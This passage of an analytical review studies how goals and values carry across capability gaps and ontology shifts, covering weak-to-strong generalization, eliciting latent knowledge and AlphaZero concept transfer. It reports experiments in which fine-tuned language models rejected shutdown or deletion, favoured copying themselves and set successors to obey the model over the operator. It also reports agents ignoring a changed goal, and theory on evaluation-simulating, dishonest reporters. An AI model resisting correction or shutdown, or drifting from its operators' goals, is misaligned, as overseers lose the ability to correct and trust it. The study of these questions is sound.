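A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that labels 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The student was a linear probe on a frozen vision network that had learned from images without labels. It reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 0.415. A probe on a less capable vision network reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so its PGR was higher, at about 0.58. PGR can therefore fall as students improve, which matters when comparing capability gaps of different sizes.

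On 22 language tasks, plain fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students. Larger students recovered more. On chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, larger students recovered less. Recovery could exceed 40% when the gap was small, but it was close to zero for the weakest supervisors. Some strong students were worse at the puzzles after fine-tuning than before.

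The third task was to train a reward model, the closest stand-in for U, and it had the worst results. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues found ways to do better, though none worked on every task. On the language tasks, they rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, they got better results by crossing the gap in steps, with each model supervising a slightly larger one. This would be encouraging if it held generally, because a self-improving agent might also change in small steps. But in preliminary tests, the stepwise method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

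### Why the student can beat its supervisor

Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the student already has the concept from its earlier training, so the weak labels only have to indicate which concept to use. They list two ways this could make their results too optimistic. One is that the students' training text probably contained much of the knowledge the tasks require, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge may never have appeared in anything people wrote. The AlexNet experiment partly answers this concern, because that student's network had previously been trained without any labels.

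The other concerns imitation. A future model trained on human data will probably be very good at predicting what its human supervisors would say, and might learn to do that instead of the task. The students in these experiments were poor at imitating their supervisors, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. To test easy imitation, the team added a sentence giving the weak model's answer to each question. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the reward for confidence, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05.

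A more important difference for ontology shifts is that computing a PGR requires correct answers, so the experiments can only cover cases where the weak supervisor is wrong and someone else knows the right answer. AlexNet may confuse two dog breeds that its student can tell apart, but ImageNet's makers have already decided how to label each breed. When a stronger system draws a distinction that nobody has drawn before, there are no correct answers to score it against. Weak-to-strong generalization is good evidence that a crude signal can pick out a concept the stronger system already has, but it doesn't show what the signal should pick out when the old concept has split in two.

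Later work supports the idea that the labels bring out existing knowledge. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints from language model training. The ability to outdo a weak supervisor was absent at first and emerged fairly sharply as training progressed. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that the strong model's gains level off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) similarly analyses weak-to-strong generalization in small two-layer networks as eliciting features from knowledge that the strong model already has.

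More supervision doesn't always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a simple regression model in which an intermediate number of weak labels works best. It cites large 2025 language-model experiments in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when student and teacher differed greatly in ability. Burns and colleagues had expected this, since a student with unlimited labels should learn to copy its teacher exactly. If a self-improving agent trained its successor on a vast number of its old evaluations, the successor might inherit the agent's errors along with its goal.

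*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to avoid this by not having the strong student imitate the weak model. Instead, it takes the difference between a better weak model and a worse one and applies it to the student's own base model. The steering vectors described earlier are also differences. But this method transfers skill in some domain, and a method that transfers skill at mathematics may not transfer concern for patients.

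### Facts that the overseers cannot check

In the hospital example, the overseers' concept didn't determine an answer. A large capability gap can also cause trouble when the concept is clear but the overseers lack the facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls this problem ELK: how to train a model to report what it knows when its overseers can't observe the answer.

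In the example, a vault protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, people judge whether the forecast video looks good, and a search picks the actions with the best-looking result. The search may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap in some form, but the people see only a diamond on a pedestal. The proposal is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

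The training data can include only cases that people can judge, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly. A direct translator converts the predictor's model into human terms. For instance, the predictor may represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", so the translator uses the diamond's coordinates to determine which description applies. A human simulator answers with whatever a person would conclude from the video, so its answers differ from the translator's only when the video would fool a person.

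To collect better data, Christiano and colleagues consider, among other methods, having a trusted person plan the tampering and then label the result, since the planner knows more about the trick than someone watching it. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer who checks for every trick a human could devise. That reporter would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows. This failure requires a capability gap. If the overseers understood everything the predictor understands, a reporter that imitates a human observer would give the same answers as one that reports what the predictor knows, so an experiment with a small gap may not reveal which kind it has produced.

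Finally, people could adopt the best model of the world that a computer can find and use it to label the data themselves. Christiano and colleagues object that the best model might have no counterpart to "diamond" or "robber", which brings the problem back to an ontology shift. Otherwise, they consider only questions with clear answers. For example, anyone who knew that the diamond had been swapped for a fake would agree that the fake is not the diamond. They set aside borderline cases like the patient on the ventilator.

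### What has been proved impossible

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the worry about human simulators into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system itself considers most probable. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most probable. The theorem makes these assumptions:

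- Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is always right in the situations used for training, but is wrong in some situation outside them.
- The training procedure is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in the training situations, meaning that it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and all the code in training is simple enough for the engineer to get right. A system that reports whether the code is correct and a system that reports what the engineer would say both get full marks, so a training procedure that selects only on marks may produce either. After training, the two systems give different answers on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to see. If the engineer makes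 predictable mistakes during training, an honest system loses marks, and under some further technical conditions every fully capable system is an evaluation simulator.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions that score equally well. Real training favours some of these solutions over others, and the finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes suggests that this bias sometimes helps. The theorem also covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour, so methods that examine its internal activity might not be subject to it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest result is.

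The argument applies even if the system isn't an agent. Friedl and colleagues use the word "agent", but their formal definition covers any system that produces a suitable rule for answering in each situation. They state that their results apply equally to non-agentic designs, such as the predictor Bengio and colleagues have proposed. Researchers can therefore study this failure in a network without goals, as long as the network knows things its evaluator doesn't. In the vault example, only the search over plans is goal-directed.

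Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its overseers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes ontology shifts. They ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the system's model. Their result is best read as a lower bound on the difficulty, since it shows that a gap in knowledge causes problems even when both share an ontology.

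### Superhuman chess

Experimenters who want a large capability gap without building a dangerous general system could use a narrow network that far exceeds people at one thing. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is an obvious candidate, because it learned entirely by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

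To find a concept, the team compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it searched and rejected. They then looked for a direction in its activations along which the chosen line scored consistently higher, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. Of the many candidates this produced, they kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero hadn't learned but could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6%. They then removed 27% of the rest because AlphaZero's own games didn't account for them better than human games did.

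Each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lessons and 24 of 51 (47%) after them. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is fair for such a small sample. They also acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though players at this level do that anyway.

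One puzzle illustrates a finer distinction. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn one square, then retreated the bishop to the same square the grandmaster chose, so the resulting positions differ only by that pawn step. In AlphaZero's line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which breaks a rule of thumb that every beginner learns. White stands better after the sacrifice if the pawn has advanced, but is lost if it hasn't.

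The main argument against concluding that concepts can cross even a very large gap is that the rules of chess fix what the game is about. AlphaZero and the grandmasters use the same board, pieces and legal moves, and both count checkmate as a win. AlphaZero's concepts may be strange, but they serve a goal that people already understand, so a grandmaster who doubts the queen sacrifice can play the position out and see who wins. On this view, the gap is one of skill within a shared ontology, and the study doesn't involve an ontology shift.

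The reply seems right about winning, which is the only thing AlphaZero pursues. It applies less well to the ideas people use to evaluate play, such as "a safe king" and "a sound sacrifice", which aren't in the rules and which people developed by studying human games. An experimenter could fit a probe for one of these ideas to positions from human games, apply it to positions that only AlphaZero reaches, and ask grandmasters whether they agree with the scores or with one another. If the grandmasters disagreed with one another about positions that the probe scored confidently, that would be a small, safe example of an old value that doesn't clearly apply to new situations.

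The direction of transfer also matters. Schut and colleagues moved concepts from the stronger system to the weaker one, whereas a goal that survives self-improvement has to carry over from the weaker system to the stronger one. They also selected concepts that a weaker player could learn, so their results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never learn. The 97.6% rejection rate isn't an estimate of that number either, because many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position.

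### More alike, or more alien?

Researchers extrapolate from today's gaps in opposite directions. If concepts converge as Huh and colleagues expect, values should become easier to carry across as systems improve. There is some support for this in chess, where McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human concepts and AlphaZero's representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The language tasks, on which larger students recovered more of the gap, are also consistent with convergence. Vision and language models also become more similar as they get larger, although correcting the similarity scores for network size removes part of the increase.

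The opposing view is that human concepts suit creatures with human limits, so a more capable system needs them less. The extreme case is Christiano and colleagues' worst case, in which the best model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to diamonds. In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, positions from its own games varied along about 5% more independent directions than positions from human games, which is a modest hint of this trend.

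Both extrapolations could be correct, and in chess they apparently are. AlphaZero has counterparts to many human concepts and also draws distinctions that grandmasters had missed, so new concepts don't have to replace old ones. This is reassuring if the aim is only to find "diamond" or "king safety" inside a stronger system. It is less reassuring about goals, because a single new distinction within an old category is enough to leave a goal undefined in cases that matter, even if every old concept survives.

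The results of Burns and colleagues also show no single trend to extrapolate, since a larger student recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less in chess. This may be because the language tasks depend on distinctions that people have already made and written about at length, while the best move in a hard chess position often depends on distinctions that few people have put into words. If so, the favourable trend holds for the knowledge that a stronger system shares with us, which becomes a smaller proportion of what the system knows when it learns mostly from its own experience.

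## Can a passive network show how an agent reinterprets its goals?

When a more capable system splits an old category in two, someone has to decide how the old goal applies to the new cases. A researcher decides this in the network experiments, but a self-improving agent might have to decide alone. Critics object that a network without goals can't show how an agent would do this. A classifier labels a crystal "diamond" without reference to what the label is for, and if the label turns out to be ambiguous, the classifier still outputs a score but doesn't act on it.

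Unlike a passive network, an agent can reinterpret its goal based on everything else it knows and wants, and then act on the new meaning. If this objection is right, a label or reward score that survives transfer between two networks has passed a much easier test than an agent's goal would face.

### Rebinding decides a question of value

Suppose Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer has learned about nuclei and decided that carbon means any nucleus with six protons. It then finds carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The agent may know every physical fact about carbon-14 and still not know whether to count it, because the people who wrote its goal had never heard of neutrons.

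Yudkowsky compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We are used to caring about whole human minds. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, chimpanzees have some of them, such as empathy and planning, but lack others, such as recursive language. Any redefinition will either include or exclude chimpanzees, so it will also decide how much we ought to care about them. Yudkowsky concludes that restating a goal in terms of newly discovered parts can depend on moral considerations of any complexity.

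An experimenter who transfers a "person" probe between networks makes the same kind of decision without noticing. If the shared inputs show only people and furniture, the transferred probe still gives a chimpanzee a score, say 0.6. Another fitting procedure, equally accurate on people and furniture, might give 0.2. Neither procedure was fitted on chimpanzees, so the scores differ only because the procedures extrapolate differently.

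The agent could ask its programmers about such cases. Yudkowsky points out that it would first have to find the programmers, and that its definition of "programmer" also belongs to the old ontology. Identifying them is probably easier than the original problem, since recognizing a few particular people is much simpler than knowing everything they value.

He also suggests separating out a more tractable part of the problem, which is to carry the goal over to clear cases, such as carbon-12, and detect unclear ones so that the agent can ask about them. Networks without goals seem well suited to studying this. An experimenter could fit many maps that do equally well on the clear cases, then look for inputs on which the transferred scores disagree. This method should detect chimpanzees as an unclear case, but it would miss a ripe green tomato if the new network gave it the same activations as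 an unripe one.

### How people handle an ontological crisis

People are agents, and they have replaced their picture of the physical world several times. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) compares them with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model contains everyday objects, and its utility function is stated in terms of them. Then a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics. The utility function takes objects with shapes and colours as input, but the new model supplies particles, so the function returns an error and the robot crashes.

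People have learned the same physics without crashing. Dai thinks this is because they never translated their values into its terms. Our everyday models still consist of ourselves, other people and "dumb matter", with pain as a property of a person. We keep this ontology and use physics only for particular tasks, such as improving a prediction. This lets us benefit from particle physics without deciding which patterns of particles count as pain.

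If a self-improving agent did the same, its goal might survive because the agent kept the old ontology alongside the new one. Dai doubts this can work for people indefinitely. It is unlikely to work in a future where someone has a vast number of copies, or where several minds merge and no clear boundary separates one person from another.

Some readers of the essay didn't think there was a crisis. One said that learning apples are made of atoms hadn't made them harder to eat. Another asked for an example of a serious moral problem of this kind, and someone offered the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain. That is a good example because answering it requires knowing which physical systems the old concept of pain covers.

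Free will shows how differently agents can respond to the same discovery. Many people's moral views assume a free will that isn't part of the physical world. Faced with evidence that humans are physical systems, some deny it, some redefine free will to fit, and some conclude that nobody has it. They have much the same evidence and began with much the same concept, so neither the evidence nor the concept determines how they reinterpret free will. A network trained to predict what people write about free will could represent all three positions without showing which one an agent would adopt.

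Dai also thinks there may be no principled way to translate our values. Evolution put our world models together piecemeal, and many people would reject a translation that seemed arbitrary. An agent could likewise examine every available translation and reject them all. Network experiments can't produce that outcome, because a least-squares fit always returns a map, however poor.

### Predictive, action-related and reflective concepts

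How hard a value is to translate may depend on the kind of concept it is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) offered a best guess at what explains most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI. He thought that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects an AI's concepts to be alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view a 10 to 20% chance of being basically correct. If it is, he wrote, a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable, because no one could faithfully express a human instruction in the AI's terms. An AI that wanted to keep humans around might replace us with something that met its concept of "human" but not ours.

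Yudkowsky's position, as he set it out in a comment on the post, is less sweeping. How much overlap he expects depends on the concept:

- **Predictive concepts** describe the natural world. He wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct thought about electrons inside an AI.
- **Action-related concepts** describe what a system can do with things. He expects less overlap here. A chair, for instance, is something to sit on, which is of little use to a system without a body.
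- **Reflective concepts** have boundaries that depend on the system's own internals. He expects the least overlap here. His example is "easy to understand", which an AI might lack altogether because it may have nothing like effort. He grants that this particular concept may be general enough to have a counterpart anyway.

The discussion added "appealing" as a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that aren't.

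Self-improvement causes a particular problem for reflective concepts. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping its code easy to understand. At first, the code it finds easy is also easy for its programmers. Then it improves itself until it can take in a million lines at once. If "easy" means easy for the agent, its goal now permits code that no person can follow. The concept's boundary moved because the agent changed, even though the files and the programmers stayed the same.

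Yudkowsky considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it, modify it or shut it down, so it depends on what counts as the system and what counts as a change to it. One participant explained that much of what people want concerns their own experiences, such as happiness and pain, and control over their own futures. A robot that wants to minimize the amount of blue in the universe has a much less reflective goal, because the goal involves the robot only if the robot is blue.

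The main reply is that any good predictor of humans must represent their values. Human values and behaviour both depend on human internals, so an efficient model of people should include their values as a fairly explicit variable. The reader who made this argument compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the right answer. Similarly, a system that predicts how people struggle to explain their values would benefit from representing what they are trying to express.

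This argument is strong and encouraging for research on passive networks, since a language model can learn such a variable just by predicting text. But the same reader saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the human values it represents. Another participant compared the AI to an adult listening to a four-year-old who thinks governments do bad things because evil people work in them. The adult can follow the child's reasoning and predict what they will say next, but would never use the idea to plan anything.

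An agent might not need to share our concepts if it can predict how we would apply them. One reader suggested that an AI told to run a company in a way people would accept could work out what people would count as "the company" or as "accepting". The reply was that this is safest while the AI can check its predictions against real people's reactions. When nobody is there to react, the AI has to extrapolate, possibly from something that merely accompanied approval in training, such as a pattern of sound in the room.

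Participants also disputed whether "what humans want" is a fact that an AI could simply discover. A thermostat can be described as wanting its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at the set temperature, and all three descriptions fit its ordinary behaviour. One participant argued that people are like thermostats to a superintelligence, so reading goals into them requires interpretation. Another objected that people, unlike thermostats, have goals that rule some imaginary situations in and others out. The objection seems right about clear cases, but in the carbon-14 and chimpanzee cases the goal may not yet rule anything in or out.

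Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky a year and a half later that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, though he wasn't confident. Even if it is, he wouldn't expect an AI to use the concept internally as a human does. They therefore disagree less about reflective concepts than the original post suggests. Yudkowsky guessed that they disagreed more about whether current training methods can reliably aim an AI at an intended goal, even if the AI has the right concept. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed much about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do so either.

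### Five meanings of "I"

The most basic reflective concept is the self. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, published in October, trained language models to give the word "I" one of five meanings:

- **Weights:** one particular set of trained parameters.
- **Instance:** one running process and its current context.
- **Family:** a whole series of models, including its fine-tuned versions and successors.
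- **Goal:** an objective, whatever it happens to be.
- **Preference:** a set of stable preferences, whatever they happen to be.

Each definition also specified what would count as the same self and what would end it. Under the Weights definition, for example, the model ends when its parameters no longer exist anywhere. Under the Goal definition, it continues as long as some system pursues the same objective.

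The team took five models with downloadable weights, one each from the Gemma, DeepSeek, gpt-oss, Qwen and Muse series, and fine-tuned each of them on every meaning, which gave 25 variants. The training data for each meaning was 1,200 short dialogues about identity, based on 100 questions that Hao and Ho wrote by hand. Another language model checked that no dialogue expressed a preference, an intention, a value judgement or a claim to consciousness, so the training changed what "I" referred to without specifying any goals or preferences.

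Hao and Ho then proposed changes that would each end one of the five things. In one scenario, an update would replace the model's parameters and delete every copy of the old ones. Both sets of parameters meet the team's requirements, and the operator leaves the decision to the model. Averaging the rates that Hao and Ho list for each model gives the following percentages of decisions to reject the change:

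| Proposed change | Untrained models | Models trained on the matching meaning | Models trained on the other four meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the parameters (Weights) | 53 | 71 | 24 |
| End the running process (Instance) | 29 | 62 | 7 |
| Retire the model series (Family) | 39 | 82 | 58 |
| Replace the objective (Goal) | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Replace the preferences (Preference) | 97 | 91 | 67 |

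In every row, models trained on the matching meaning resisted the change more than models trained on the other meanings. Hao and Ho report increases of 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 percentage points, in the same order. These are close to the differences between the last two columns, but Hao and Ho describe them as increases over the untrained models. Their own rates for each model don't support that description, because the Goal variants resisted no more than the untrained models and the Preference variants resisted slightly less.

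The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's. A new meaning of "I" influences which changes a model resists, but it doesn't always make the model resist more. For four of the five changes, training on a meaning that didn't match the change lowered resistance, while training on the matching meaning mostly prevented the drop or raised resistance. The averages for the untrained model are also unreliable because gpt-oss usually refused to answer before training. It reached a decision about deleting its parameters in only 9 of 64 responses.

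The results for copies are clearer. Hao and Ho described to each model another deployment exactly like its own and asked whether the two were the same individual. The untrained models almost never answered yes. The Weights, Goal and Preference variants answered yes 70 to 83% of the time, the Family variants 39% of the time, and the Instance variants never.

The variants' definitions of "I" affected which shutdown plans they approved. When a plan would shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to an identical deployment, the Weights variants approved 74% of the time. When the replacement came from an unrelated series, they approved 18% of the time. The Instance variants rejected both plans in nearly all cases, since either would end their process. A general dislike of being shut down wouldn't produce this pattern.

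Average approval for making an extra copy of the model, with no benefit to the task, rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% for the four meanings that allow more than one self. Gemma was an exception, with approval falling from 69% in the untrained model to no more than 12% in its trained variants.

### Shaping a successor

Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure their own successors. In the first scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor at the operator's request and will be retired, though a backup will be kept. The model can train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate individual that takes instructions from the operator.

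In the second scenario, the model prepares training data from six groups of examples, each of which defines identity differently. It can keep the groups equal or increase one to half of the data. Averaged over the five models, the percentages were:

| Meaning of "I" | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model first | Successor obeys the operator | Model increases the share of its own meaning |
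|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4 | 0 | 96 | – |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 | 77 |
| Instance | 10 | 4 | 86 | 69 |
| Family | 48 | 8 | 43 | 88 |
| Goal | 44 | 10 | 46 | 77 |
| Preference | 43 | 17 | 41 | 67 |

The variants that could regard a successor as another self often chose to make it their continuation. In the scenario, the model is deciding how to configure the successor, and the continuation option doesn't mention disobeying anyone, although Hao and Ho describe this choice as going against the operator's instruction. The option to put the model's own instructions first is more troubling. The Preference variants chose it 17% of the time, while the untrained models never did.

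A third scenario tested whether the models passed on their self-concept to spread their belief about what a self is or to continue the thing they identified with. The Goal variants could give the successor their own objective or a different one, and could also train it to identify with whichever objective it had. They kept their own objective in 98% of responses, and the Family and Preference variants made the equivalent choice in 94% and 96%. Almost no responses combined identity training with a different objective, lineage or set of preferences, as would be expected if a model were only spreading its belief. Hao and Ho conclude that the models were trying to continue themselves.

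That conclusion is doubtful, because the untrained models also kept their own preferences in about 98% of responses. More importantly, Hao and Ho asked variants of three of the models to configure the successor of an unrelated deployment. The Goal variants kept that deployment's objective 93% of the time, compared with 97% for their own. For the Preference variants, the figures were 87% and 94%. A model trying to continue itself has no reason to preserve an unrelated deployment's preferences. The models may instead treat keeping the existing settings as the sensible default for any successor.

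### Are these answers goals or only text?

The case against calling these answers goals is fairly strong. Each answer was a reply to a single message, the models had no tools, and the answers had no consequences. The scenarios also removed any practical difference between the options, so an answer shows only what decides the choice when the options are otherwise equal. It doesn't show whether the model would give up anything for what it chose, as someone with a goal usually would. Language models also learn from human writing, in which characters who are about to cease existing tend to object. Since the dialogues included the premise that deletion ends the model, ordinary text prediction could have produced the refusal.

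However, a language-model agent acts by producing text. If software carried out the model's replies, a reply of "decline" would stop the update whether or not we called its cause a goal. The answers also followed from the definitions in situations the dialogues never mentioned. For example, the Weights variants accepted deletion because an identical copy would remain.

The study is therefore good evidence that redefining a reflective concept can change a system's choices, even when the training doesn't mention values, but weak evidence that a model would work to bring those choices about. A better test of that would give the model tools and attach a drawback to its preferred option, for example by letting it keep its old parameters only if it accepted worse performance on its task. It is also unclear whether the new meanings of "I" would survive further training, because Hao and Ho used a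 single random seed and little fine-tuning.

### Agents that act on their goals

Small agents in mazes provide a cleaner example of a goal that splits. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in eight-by-eight mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes with two other objects. For example, an agent trained only to find red crosses might face a red ring and a black cross. Training never required it to choose between colour and shape as the goal, but now it has to go to one object first.

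The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent, even though nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between the two objects' scores. Under this rule, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, should choose A over C about 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. In 90% of the test pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more often.

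Shape usually mattered more than colour, which agrees with earlier findings about the type of image-processing network these agents use. This supports using passive networks as stand-ins, because a feature that a passive network picks up easily may also dominate an agent's goal when the goal splits.

Brown and Young also retrained many agents on a second goal, and preferences from the first stage persisted even for features that the second goal didn't include. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and was slower to value the new feature. For instance, an agent trained first on red crosses and then on black crosses would value crosses strongly and black only weakly. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably. To predict how an agent will extend its goal, a researcher may therefore need to know the order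 in which it learned its goals as well as its current concepts.

These agents don't reinterpret anything in Yudkowsky's sense, since they never consider what their goal meant. Their training determined that meaning in advance. A self-improving agent might resolve some of the ambiguities in its goal the same way, before it could think about them.

Language-model agents receive their goals as text, which leaves more room for interpretation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (March 2026) had such agents manage a simulated investment fund. The agents had instructions to maximize profit but received messages from others urging them to reduce emissions. Apart from minor lapses, all the models except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds.

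Other models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a separate test, the team changed the written goal partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, apparently because their own earlier actions outweighed the new instruction. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more robust. A preliminary experiment set in an emergency room suggested that inherited drift also depends heavily on the task.

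Some agents identified the correct goal and still didn't follow it. In one experiment, they put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they already held. In a related test, ambiguous instructions were part of the problem. GPT-5-mini improved greatly once its instructions stated that the budget included existing holdings, but most of the other models improved little or not at all. An interpretability researcher might well find the correct goal represented inside such an agent, so finding a goal in a network's activations is not enough to show that it controls what the system does.

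A self-improving agent could have this problem each time it hands over to a successor. The successor may receive a record of the agent's actions and a statement of its goal, and the two may conflict.

### Which concepts can a passive network test?

A passive network is a reasonable place to test predictive concepts such as "diamond" or "ripe", because a network may need them just to predict its data. Researchers can also use one to test reflective concepts as they apply to people. For example, whether a person would find a proof easy to understand is a fact about people, so a researcher could train a probe on readers' ratings, transfer it to another network and check it against new ratings. Researchers can test much of what we call human values in the same way, as long as the question is what people value.

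Action-related concepts are harder to test because they depend on what a system does with them. Even Grant's counting networks shared number representations less well when they had been trained to use the number differently. A classifier may recognize doors in photographs without representing what happens when someone opens one. A network trained to predict the effects of actions would be a better stand-in, even if it never chose an action itself.

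Experiments on passive networks mostly can't study a system's concepts about itself. An ordinary image classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture, so it has nothing like effort, and a search for the concept "easy for this network" would find confidence at best. Language models are a partial exception because they can answer questions about themselves, as in Hao and Ho's study, but the experimenters in that study had to supply the self-concept.

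This limit matters in practice for corrigibility. A passive language model can learn which changes people would call corrections, and a researcher can check whether that concept transfers to another model. But the transferred concept doesn't specify what an agent takes itself to be, and that determines whether the agent would see the deletion of its own parameters as a correction or as its end.

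## What does deliberate self-modification add?

An agent that regards the loss of its parameters as its own death has a reason to influence what replaces them. In the network experiments, an experimenter trains a second network, fits a map between the two and checks whether the value survived, so the first network plays no part in choosing its replacement. A self-improving agent would choose its own next version and judge the candidates by its current goals. That might protect a goal through an ontology shift, because the agent could reject any version that would pursue something else. But those current goals are defined in terms of the ontology the agent is about to replace, and no transfer between networks reproduces this problem.

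### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He explained why in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A change to a system's own software affects everything the system does afterwards, so a faster algorithm helps indefinitely, but a slight change to the goal does indefinite harm by the standard of the present goal. An agent that loves books would avoid any change that might make it want to burn them. Omohundro expects such agents to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to make their goals explicit so that changes made by later versions also serve those goals.

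He allows three exceptions. An agent might change its utility function if the function refers to itself, if a new taste for revenge would deter an enemy, or if the function takes up too much storage. He considers the storage case unlikely, but it matters more when an ontology shift is coming, because the agent would delete the parts it never expects to use, and its present ontology shapes that expectation. A hospital system built before ventilators might delete a clause about patients whose hearts beat after their brains have stopped, and then lack the clause when such patients appeared.

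Omohundro also describes a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to maximize the count, it can raise the count without playing. He points out that a goal about what happens in the world avoids this problem. But such a goal depends on the agent's model of the world, which brings back de Blanc's difficulty.

### When the argument holds

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the policy π′ that it will use from the next step onwards. (A new utility function counts as a new policy, because it changes what the agent does.) A "realistic" agent values an action a by

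Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π′)].

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history one step later, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later utility less weight. V is the utility the agent expects if π′ makes every choice from then on. The agent scores all of this with u, its current utility function.

A "hedonistic" agent evaluates the future using whatever utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself.

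Suppose a chess program has ten games left to play and wins half its games. It can leave itself alone, install a better search that would win seven of the ten, or change its utility function so that every outcome scores 1. After that last change it would stop trying and lose every game. Without discounting, the three kinds of agent expect these totals:

| Change | Realistic | Hedonistic | Ignorant |
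|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Better search | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Every outcome scores 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

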